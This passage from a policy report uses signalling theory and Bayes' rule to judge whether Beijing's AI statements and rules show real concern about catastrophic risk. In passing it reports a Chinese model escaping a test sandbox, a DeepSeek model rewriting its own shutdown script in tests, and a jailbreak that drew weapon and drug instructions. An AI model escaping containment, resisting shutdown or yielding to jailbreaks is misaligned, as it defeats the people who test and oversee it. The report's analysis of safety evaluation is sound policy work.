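American leaders have the opposite incentive, because their country would lose its lead in a slowdown. When reporters asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). ABC News reported that he also said "whoever wins AI, wins". Qi noted that House Speaker Mike Johnson argued the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Johnson's argument is about what the country would lose by stopping, so someone who thought the danger was real could make it too.

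In the example, a leading state that valued the added safety at 4 instead of 8 would still lose 2 from a joint slowdown. It would be somewhat concerned but have a good reason to play down the danger. If 70% of concerned leaders and 90% of unconcerned ones would dismiss the risk in public, an observer who thought a leader had a 30% chance of being concerned should lower that only to 25% after a dismissal. Anyone who discounts Chinese calls for restraint because China is behind should also discount Trump's dismissals because the United States is ahead.

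### Why a worried state might do nothing

A state that intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it publicly, because it will never face the penalty for backing down. Yoder finds few ways to reassure others without losing something, partly because audiences punish broken assurances less than broken threats. Most methods scholars have suggested, such as cutting armed forces or signing arms agreements that favour the other side, leave even a peaceful state more exposed, possibly to third countries as well as to its rival. Peaceful states may therefore make only small gestures, which hostile states can copy without giving up much.

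If the United States delayed its best models to reassure China, it would also give every other country and company that carried on time to catch up. Even a government that fears a catastrophe may therefore refuse to slow down alone.

A concerned government may also do nothing because it expects to benefit from the work of others, which economists call free-riding. Yoder's example is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which kept its own tariffs high while Britain maintained an open world economy. The British couldn't easily tell whether the Americans disliked that economic order or were happy to leave the work to Britain.

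Safety research invites free-riding because anyone can use a published method. Suppose a research programme costs 6 and is worth 8 to each of two concerned countries, whichever one pays for it. A country that pays gains 2. A country that waits gains 8 if the other pays and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting is better if the other country is more than 25% likely to pay, so both may leave the work undone even though either would gain by doing it alone.

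Testing can also benefit other countries. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials could learn about a weakness in a Chinese model from tests the British government had funded.

These motives make inaction much weaker evidence of indifference. Suppose that 40% of concerned governments would adopt a safety programme, 30% would hold back for fear of exploitation, and 30% would leave the work to others. Suppose also that 15% of unconcerned governments would adopt it for other reasons. An observer who starts 30% confident that a government is concerned should lower that to 23% after seeing it do nothing. An observer who overlooked both motives, and assumed that 90% of concerned governments would act, would wrongly lower it to 5%.

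Some kinds of inaction are harder to excuse, such as failing to check whether the country's own chatbots help people make biological weapons. Quick checks give a rival very little advantage, so a government that neglects them can't plausibly say it was afraid of being exploited, though it may lack the experts to do them. Foreign institutes can test unreleased models only if the developers give them access, so the government can't say it was relying on others either, unless its companies had given that access.

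### When one rule serves several aims

The same act can have several possible motives, only some of which threaten a rival. Yoder lists four for China's push to control the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. The United States has little reason to worry about China seeking resources or affirming its national identity, but the other two motives threaten US interests. A state with hostile aims will claim a harmless motive, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it said it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans.

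States making threats have more reason to be open about their priorities, because they want concessions on what they value most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to defend Berlin more believable.

A government that wants to seem concerned about AI can describe almost any rule as a safety measure. Even its own experts may give several motives for the same document. Commentary on China's 2025 framework said the principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, The Straits Times reported. It also said the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad, according to China Media Project.

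Domestic order is another possible motive. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's fear of people using AI to tear society apart is more immediate than its fear of rogue AI. China's rules for testing chatbots closely fit that more immediate fear, but observers disagree about what the rules show.

#### What the rules require

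Most of the details are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to AI services that generate content for the public, and mainly targets those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the sampled answers from the finished model must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

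According to China Media Project, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and should update it every month. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity. One set of sample questions, partly written by an organisation that helped to draft the standard, checks whether a model answers that calling for human rights can threaten state power.

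The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as "recommended", so it is not strictly compulsory. But a company can't legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration and met that agency's standards, so in practice it has little choice about being tested. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) notes, however, that companies are rushing to develop new models and may not follow all the detailed guidelines.

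#### Does "safety" mean control of speech?

China Media Project argues that these rules show what Chinese institutions usually mean by AI safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to test their models, and some Western researchers took this as a sign that the two countries' developers agreed about catastrophic risks. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. China Media Project infers that the signatories probably meant this kind of testing, which puts the Party's political security first.

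The content rules also cover things any government might regulate. CSET concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Party finds objectionable, but the risks listed in an earlier version included algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The title doesn't settle the question, because *anquan* can be translated as "security" or "safety". The Chinese authors chose "security", while CSET's translators chose "safety" because the text is mostly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems.

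If this reading is right, the tests are no evidence of concern about catastrophe. A government that had never heard of loss of control would have introduced them anyway, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The lack of tests for catastrophic risk would be unsurprising, and if the state began testing for it, that would mark a real change in what it meant by safety.

China Media Project also compared how Chinese models handled political and dangerous requests. When it asked models from DeepSeek and Zhipu about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture, they gave stock answers about the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. In later tests, it used a simple jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, to get accurate instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl from DeepSeek-R1. The same trick had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since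 fixed the problem.

The contrast suggests that companies work harder on what their regulator checks. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the researchers asked the political question directly but used a trick to get the dangerous instructions. A trick might have defeated the political safeguards too.

#### Could the same system test for catastrophic risk?

People who want China to regulate catastrophic risk draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same rules. Chinese regulators already have the legal authority to demand tests, a filing system that can keep a model off the market, and companies that are used to complying. Regulators who can make developers test for thousands of political errors could also make them test whether a model helps build biological weapons.

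This reading gives reason for hope about what China could do, but it makes the absence of such tests look worse. The cheaper the tests are to add, the more likely it is that a concerned government would have added them. Suppose that if the tests were cheap, 70% of concerned governments would adopt them, as would 30% of unconcerned ones, some of them for show. If the tests were expensive, 20% and 5% would. An observer who starts 30% confident that the government is concerned should then end at the following confidence levels.

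| | Confidence if the government adopts the tests | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests are cheap to add** | 50% | 16% |
| **Tests are expensive to add** | 63% | 27% |

The true cost is probably somewhere in between. The filing system exists, but much of the testing method would have to be new. A 90% pass mark may be good enough for politically awkward answers, but a model that gave usable instructions for making a pathogen one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. Testing whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can escape its restrictions takes long experiments in isolated environments, which a bank of questions can't replace. The standard also applies only to services for the public, but a model could escape control while its developer was still using it privately.

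The existing rules cover catastrophic risk only marginally. Instructions for making a bomb might count as promoting terrorism, which is one of the 31 risks. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that come closer to covering it. The agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. But a government unconcerned about catastrophe would also want this, to prevent ordinary damage such as agents deleting customers' files. Neither the standard's 90% test nor the guidelines, as The Straits Times describes them, require a company to show before launch that its model can't escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

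A broader Chinese AI law may soon provide better evidence. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into such legislation. If Beijing passes a law that keeps the political tests and adds none for catastrophic risk, the omission will be harder to explain as an oversight.

### How to isolate the motive

An act is better evidence of concern if an unconcerned government would have no reason to do it. Analysts can therefore start by listing the other purposes a measure might serve.

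| Measure | Why an unconcerned government might want it |
|---|---|
| **Testing chatbots' answers on politics, bias and privacy** | To control speech and protect consumers |
| **Testing whether public models help to make biological weapons** | To prevent terrorism |
| **Making AI agents easier to stop and correct** | To make products reliable, and to settle who is responsible when they fail |
| **Testing whether models that only their developer uses could escape control** | To protect the developer's own computers, but for little else |
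| **Blocking the open release of a model that has failed a danger test** | To keep the model from rivals |

Rules for models that never reach the public are especially useful evidence of China's concern about catastrophic risk. Censors have little reason to care what a model writes if only the company's own engineers can read it. If Beijing required companies to check such models for signs that they could copy themselves or resist shutdown, political control would therefore be a poor explanation for the rule. The same rule would also be informative in the United States, because it would not help sell American AI abroad.

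A choice that damages the government's other aims can be even more revealing. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. China Media Project notes that open-source AI has been part of China's national strategy since 2021, and that Xi promised in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation with other countries. If Beijing stopped a leading company from releasing a model's weights because the model had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, it would be acting against that strategy.

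Analysts would still have to rule out other motives for blocking the release. The company might want to charge for access, or the armed forces might want to keep the model for themselves. Concern about catastrophic risk would be the better explanation if officials published the test result, let safer models stay open and kept the dangerous one out of military use.

A test this demanding is informative mainly when a government passes it. Suppose 30% of concerned governments and only 3% of unconcerned ones would block the release. If an observer was 30% confident that a government was concerned, that confidence should rise to 81% if the government blocked the release. It should fall only to 24% if the government allowed the release, because most concerned governments would have done the same.

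The rival can also make a state's motives easier to read by reducing what the state gains from pretending. Yoder suggests that a stronger state could maintain limited containment whatever the rising state does. Sheehan recommends that the United States keep its chip controls whatever China does about safety, which would give China less to gain by feigning concern. But a Chinese government that was truly concerned would get no reward either, and might decide that cooperation was pointless.

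Yoder also suggests removing constraints on the rising state, for instance by withdrawing from a region, and observing what it does. The equivalent for AI would be to let China buy advanced chips and see whether it still supported limits once it had caught up. This would test China's intentions directly, but if China no longer supported limits, the United States would already have given up much of its lead.

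## Do observers read signals the way the theory says?

In signalling models, a receiver revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows how each type of sender would behave. Real receivers may do neither, so even an act that only worried states would take can fail to persuade them.

An act is informative if concerned states are more likely to perform it than unconcerned ones, but whether observers believe it depends on whether they think this is true. Russia's true warning in July 1914 did not persuade Germany. In September 1938, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, believed Hitler's false private assurance that he would not occupy the rest of Czechoslovakia if the two sides could agree on the Sudetenland, the country's German-speaking border region. Hitler gave up nothing by saying this, but Chamberlain told the Cabinet that Hitler "would not go back on his word", as Yarhi-Milo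 recounts in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013).

An act must be informative to help an analyst judge whether Beijing fears AI, but a government can use it to reassure a rival only if the rival also believes it.

### Do costly signals persuade leaders?

According to Quek, the evidence that costly signals work is mixed, and policymakers rarely mention the logic of sinking costs when they send such signals. In Quek's own experiments on ordinary people, small sunk costs did little to make threats credible. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both the politicians and the public saw a state as more determined when it tied its hands or sank costs.

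The politicians differed widely, though, in how credible they found the same signal. The differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. A government therefore can't predict from a signal's cost alone how persuasive it will be, because that also depends on who is in office in the other country.

Leaders also discuss signals with advisers. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes, reports a large experiment comparing how groups and individuals judge an adversary's resolve. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. If committees treat AI the same way, a security council that has already decided what Beijing wants may be harder to persuade than any of its members would be alone.

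### The Iran nuclear deal

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studies reassurance instead of threats, using the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and inspections to check them, in return for sanctions relief. A government determined to build a bomb would have found those terms much harder to accept than one that was not, so Iran's agreement should have reassured Americans who distrusted it.

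The usual models treat the cost of a signal as a property of the signal. Kertzer and his two co-authors thought it would also depend on the person receiving it, because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. People accept information that fits their wider beliefs and look for faults in information that doesn't. The researchers tested this in two survey experiments on members of the American public.

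The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs. Costly signals therefore pushed opinions further apart, whereas the standard models predict that they would bring them closer together. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state needs to know something about its audience's outlook to signal successfully.

This is a problem for anyone designing a reassuring step on AI. If China opened its data centres to inspectors, the Americans most impressed might be those who already favoured an agreement. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so ratification would depend on senators whom the inspections had done little to persuade.

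The experiments used a real deal that Americans already had opinions about. This makes them more realistic than experiments about an unnamed country, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because Republicans in Congress overwhelmingly opposed the deal and some respondents may have been reacting to President Obama as much as to Iran. Attitudes to China are less partisan in the United States, so Americans might be less divided over a Chinese signal, or divided in a different way.

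Another objection is that these participants were members of the public, while officials decide whether to trust a rival. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that scholars had exaggerated the gap between the two groups. Together with the differences among Knesset members, this suggests that officials aren't immune to the pattern.

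### When should the same evidence drive people apart?

Observers can all reason well and still disagree after a signal. In the table below, the first three observers start with different levels of confidence that a state is concerned, but agree that its act has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Observer | Confidence before | Likelihood ratio used | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptic** | 10% | 3 | 25% |
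| **Undecided** | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| **Optimist** | 90% | 3 | 96% |
| **Sceptic who suspects a trick** | 10% | 2/3 | 7% |

The first three become more confident. Observers who share a likelihood ratio must move in the same direction, however far apart they start. Yet the gap between the sceptic and the undecided observer grows from 40 percentage points to 50, although both have tripled their odds. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. The optimist gains only 6 points, because someone who is nearly certain has little room to move. In the experiments, the Americans who needed least reassurance about Iran moved most. Under Bayes' rule, they should have moved least if they were already close to certain. If they were merely undecided, ordinary updating could explain some of the pattern. Kertzer and his co-authors say only that their results are consistent with motivated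 scepticism, which seems about right.

There must be a further cause when the same act moves two observers' beliefs in opposite directions. The observer in the last row thinks that 60% of unconcerned governments would perform the act but only 40% of concerned ones would, perhaps because an unconcerned government has more to gain from a rival that slows down. This view may be mistaken, but it isn't irrational. Two people who disagree in this way can argue about how governments behave and look for cases that would settle the question.

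Motivated reasoning is harder to deal with because the analyst starts with a conclusion and adjusts the ratio to fit it. Suppose an analyst accepts the earlier estimate that 30% of concerned governments and 3% of unconcerned ones would block the open release of a dangerous model. When Beijing blocks one, the analyst thinks of a commercial motive and decides that 30% of unconcerned governments would have done the same. This lowers the ratio from 10 to 1, so the analyst's confidence that Beijing is concerned stays at 30% when it should have risen to 81%. People can nearly always think of an innocent or a sinister explanation afterwards, so the ratio should reflect how likely that explanation seemed before the event.

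### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and interviews with former officials to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the United States judged the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. If signalling theory is right, officials should have changed their minds after costly signals such as invasions, withdrawals and arms treaties. Yarhi-Milo proposed instead that leaders would attend to information that was vivid or fitted their expectations and theories, while intelligence services would rely on what they were best at measuring.

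President Carter's advisers interpreted the same Soviet acts differently. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia in 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had distrusted Moscow from the start, saw "a larger design", while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw opportunism. Carter agreed with Vance until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He then said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. Vance called the invasion an aberration and thought its main motive was defensive.

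Carter was reacting to more than the size of the invasion. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and believed they understood each other. Brezhnev's excuse, that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, struck Carter as an insult to his intelligence.

Reagan changed his mind in the other direction. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections both influenced him, as the theory predicts. So did four summit meetings and a much smaller gesture, the exit permits that Moscow quietly gave to some of the people on a list Reagan had handed over. His first defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was not reassured by any of it. Weinberger acknowledged in 1990 that Gorbachev had agreed to exactly the missile treaty Reagan wanted, but still denied that this meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". In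 2002 he pointed out that Gorbachev remained a committed communist. Yarhi-Milo notes that Weinberger had also spent far less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan had, so stubbornness may not fully explain his view.

Intelligence services judged other states' intentions by their weapons. In April 1938, British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American intelligence analysts treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. George Tenet, who later headed the CIA, admitted that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

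Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, so the study can't show that relying on personal impressions is always a mistake. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrous, but many people would say Reagan judged Gorbachev well. Costly acts also changed some minds in all three cases. Even Chamberlain stopped trusting Hitler's promises after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The archives support a weaker version of the theory, in which very large acts eventually persuade most observers and smaller ones persuade those who are receptive.

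American agencies can count China's chips and data centres more easily than they can measure its leaders' fears about AI, so they may infer ambition from the hardware. A president who has met Xi several times may rely on personal impressions from those meetings. Officials could overlook rules for testing AI models, which are neither easy to count nor vivid, even where they are the best evidence available.

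### Readings of China that no evidence could change

A sceptic has good grounds to dismiss Xi's warnings as cheap talk, CnAISDA as a symbolic body and the chatbot rules as censorship. Together, though, these judgements can become a habit of explaining away whatever Beijing does next. A sceptic who can't name any act that would count as evidence of concern is no longer reading signals. Such a sceptic could dismiss even binding tests for dangerous capabilities as a way to control Chinese companies, and a blocked release as a way to keep a good model from foreigners.

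Observers who dismiss weak evidence piece by piece also lose information. Five independent acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise an observer's confidence from 30% to 61%, while a sceptic who rounded every ratio down to 1 would stay at 30%. If the five acts came from only two independent decisions, however, confidence should rise only to about 42%.

Sympathetic observers make the opposite mistake when they forget this. Someone who gave each of thirteen overlapping statements a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and multiplied them would raise a probability of 30% to 93%. Selective quotation like that in MIRI's memo can have a similar effect. Such selection may come from noticing mainly what one hopes to find, although advocates also leave things out on purpose. A sympathetic observer can also explain away inaction, by taking a safety law as evidence that Beijing is worried and the lack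 of one as evidence that it is worried but afraid America would take advantage.

That last move violates Bayes' rule. An observer's confidence today has to equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by their probabilities. In the example from the start of the report, an observer at 30% should put the probability that the state acts at 32%. Acting would raise the observer's confidence to 56% and not acting would lower it to 18%, so the weighted average is 30%. Nobody can consistently expect to become more confident whatever happens. A sceptic who treats Chinese silence as indifference and Chinese warnings as proof of deceit makes the same mistake, as does a Chinese analyst who sees American racing as a bid for dominance and American calls for a slowdown as containment.

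Trying to see things from the other side may not correct these misreadings. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), a survey experiment in China and the United States. Taking the other country's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation, perhaps because imagining the rival's point of view made the rival seem more threatening.

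### Writing the test down first

A more promising remedy is for observers to write down in advance what would change their minds. A useful entry includes an act, a deadline, and estimates of how likely a concerned and an unconcerned government would each be to perform the act by then. For example, an analyst might estimate that a concerned Beijing has a 25% chance, and an unconcerned Beijing a 5% chance, of requiring companies by the end of 2027 to test models used only by their own engineers for signs that the models could escape control. If the analyst starts with a 30% probability that Beijing is concerned, they are then committed to raising it to 68% if the rule appears by the deadline and lowering it to 25% if it doesn't.

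Fixing the numbers in advance makes them harder to adjust after the event and makes it easier to see when a test is too demanding. A sceptic may insist on a unilateral halt to all advanced training, which perhaps 1% of concerned governments and 0.1% of unconcerned ones would order. But if Beijing doesn't order a halt, confidence that it is concerned should stay at almost exactly 30%, because hardly any concerned government would order one either.

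A written test can be specific and checkable but still be a bad one. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would not believe in German aggression against Britain "unless and until" Germany broke the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Germany renounced the agreement only in April 1939, after it had taken Austria and Czechoslovakia, and until then the test gave Henderson a reason to discount all other evidence. It is safer to use several tests, including some that a state could pass or fail within months.

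Reagan did better with a public list. From 1987 he named things Gorbachev could do to show that Soviet intentions had changed, including leaving Afghanistan, releasing certain dissidents and being more open about security policy. Because the list was public, Moscow knew what would count. That helps a sincere government that doesn't know how to prove itself, but it also lets an insincere one see which items require the least sacrifice. An analyst who publishes tests for Beijing should therefore choose acts that an unconcerned government would still not want to carry out after reading the tests, and might keep a few other tests private.

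The probabilities are still guesses, and a biased analyst can write down biased ones. No list will cover everything. Few Americans in 1985, for example, would have thought to include competitive Soviet elections. When a state does something nobody foresaw, the analyst can partly make up for the gap by describing the act to colleagues without naming the country and asking how many unconcerned governments would have done it. Each colleague should answer alone, before the group meets.

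## How do the tests apply to an actual record?

Governments have been acting and speaking on AI for several years, so analysts also have a record to judge while they wait for new evidence. Signalling theory suggests five questions to ask of any act:

1. Who sent it?
2. Would an unconcerned state have done it?
3. What did it cost, and who paid?
4. Could outsiders see a breach?
5. What did the state do that points the other way?

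An analyst who knows how costly an act was and how visible a breach would be can better estimate how readily an unconcerned state would have done the same. Asking who sent the signal makes the analyst less likely to credit a government with something a company or a professor did, and looking for contrary acts makes them less likely to collect only the evidence they like.

### The pledge by 17 companies

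In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Each promised to put someone in charge of safety, test models before release, protect data, and tell the public about its models' limits. They also promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but each can set its own. The promised tests concentrate on how well models perform in fields such as education, finance and law. The promise closest to catastrophic risk is to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

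The state was involved in this pledge. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, explains that the industry ministry guides the alliance, and that CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, announced the commitments. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge that laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry may therefore be using the new pledge to prepare for regulation.

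An unconcerned government would have had little reason to object, though. The companies pay for the work, and they had to do some of it anyway to satisfy regulators. The pledge closely follows the commitments that companies from other countries made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. Those commitments centre on red lines for severe risks and what a company will do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it welcomed AI.

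Outsiders would struggle to tell if a signatory broke the pledge. The pledge sets no penalties, and CAICT, which is well placed to check on the signatories, rarely names them. According to *ChinAI #351*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT's tests found high safety and security risks in Chinese models, but CAICT published most of the results without naming the developers.

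Companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 under the name of CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign, an absence AI Frontiers called conspicuous. Even a company that prominent could hardly have refused an order from Beijing to sign, so signing was probably voluntary. The signatures are therefore better evidence about the companies than about the state. Thirteen companies have also signed an alliance pledge on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

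### Who kept the Seoul commitments?

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) require each signatory to publish a safety framework. Three of the twenty signatories are Chinese. Zhipu signed at the summit, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. METR is an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve companies that had published such a framework, none of them Chinese.

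If nationality made no difference, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among the eight that had not published would be only about 5%. Their failure to publish is therefore some evidence about China in particular, though three companies are a tiny sample. Publishing a framework is also only the start of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading American developers have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

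Zhipu, now Z.ai, has since done more. In November 2026, two and a half years after the Seoul summit, its staff and Concordia AI produced a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. The framework will be better evidence that Z.ai is keeping its promise once outsiders can see the company apply it to its own models.

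#### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2026 it published a policy of its own. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company compares a new model with those already available:

- If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can release its weights once it passes the ordinary safety assessment.
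- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the world's leading models, DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, add safeguards, and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- If it matches or beats the leading models, DeepSeek also needs written evidence of a sufficient margin of safety before it can release the weights.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the company must test candidates for open release without the safeguards it uses on its website, since people who download a model can run it without them. In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

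The policy is much more specific than the 2024 pledge, but its tiers depend on what competitors do. If another company released a dangerous model openly, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into the lowest tier. This makes some sense, because anyone could already download the more dangerous model, but it also lets one careless company loosen the standard for others. Outsiders can see which models DeepSeek releases, but not the internal records behind each decision. The company will give up little until it holds back a model it could have released.

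Moonshot has already made a small sacrifice. In October 2026 it removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) notes that a week earlier Beijing had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot may have been worried about hackers, or it may have wanted to make sure it could still offer the model abroad.

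### Shanghai AI Lab's tests

Shanghai AI Lab is backed by the government, so it is closer to the state than these companies are. Its framework, written with Concordia AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the framework to assess Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. The researchers used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so researchers abroad can more easily compare the results with their own.

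The laboratory has continued this work. For version 1.5 of the report (Shanghai AI Lab, 2026), from February, it used harder scenarios in five areas, examined how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the dangers. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework, so the laboratory's work has influenced a leading developer.

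An unconcerned government would have no use for self-replication tests, but it might still let a prestigious laboratory study whatever its foreign peers were studying, since this would require little of the government. The evidence of concern would be much stronger if a regulator made companies use the framework before launching a model.

### When does a company or a scholar speak for the state?

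An act by someone outside government is evidence of the state's concern only if that concern would have made the act more likely. Suppose that 40% of leading companies would publish a policy like DeepSeek's under an unconcerned government, to reassure customers, and 50% would do so under a concerned government that encouraged them. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so an observer who was 30% confident that the government was concerned should raise that to 35%. If the government required such policies by law, the observer should judge the law instead.

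Chinese companies' safety work may still hint at what officials want. Asia Society found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. DeepSeek might therefore have written its policy because it expected new rules. It also had a more immediate reason to look careful, because it depends on officials for approvals. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

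Scholars are further from the decisions. MIRI cites Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Beijing has let Zeng and others keep issuing warnings, which suggests that it doesn't consider the warnings harmful. But the government gives up nothing by tolerating these scholars, and may gain goodwill abroad. Their views become evidence about the state when officials adopt them in policy, and stronger evidence when a ministry spends money or restricts companies because of them.

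At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition" in AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. The warning was cheap talk to a foreign audience, but because Ding was a serving official, it was a signal from the government, unlike Zeng's signature.

### Scoring eight Chinese acts

In the table below, a sympathetic reader and a sceptical one each assign likelihood ratios to eight parts of China's record. The sceptic's outlook resembles McGuire's in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. All the ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

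| Act | Mechanism | Cost | Rival explanation | Sympathetic ratio | Sceptical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signing the Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | Cheap talk | Almost none | Nearly any government would have signed | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| **Company pledge guided by the industry ministry, 2024** | Cheap talk, since a breach has no penalty | Some staff time, at the companies' expense | Matching foreign practice | 1.2 | 1.0 |
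| **Founding CnAISDA, 2025** | Installment cost | Very small | A voice in international talks | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| **Shanghai AI Lab's framework and tests, 2025–26** | Sunk cost | Researchers' time and computing power | Scientific prestige | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| **Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026** | Cheap talk | None | Winning over developing countries | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **Framework 3.0, September 2026** | Cheap talk, partly to companies and officials | Almost none | An agency protecting its influence | 1.5 | 1.1 |
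| **Draft export controls on AI, October 2026** | Installment cost, if adopted | Lost business abroad, mostly for companies | Keeping technology from rivals | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| **No compulsory tests for escape from human control, as of December 2026** | Inaction | None | Such tests are hard to design | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The sceptic gives Xi's speech a ratio of 1.0 because Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and the speech's warning about control was the security half of that pair. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi called for open-source AI under one heading and for security under the next.

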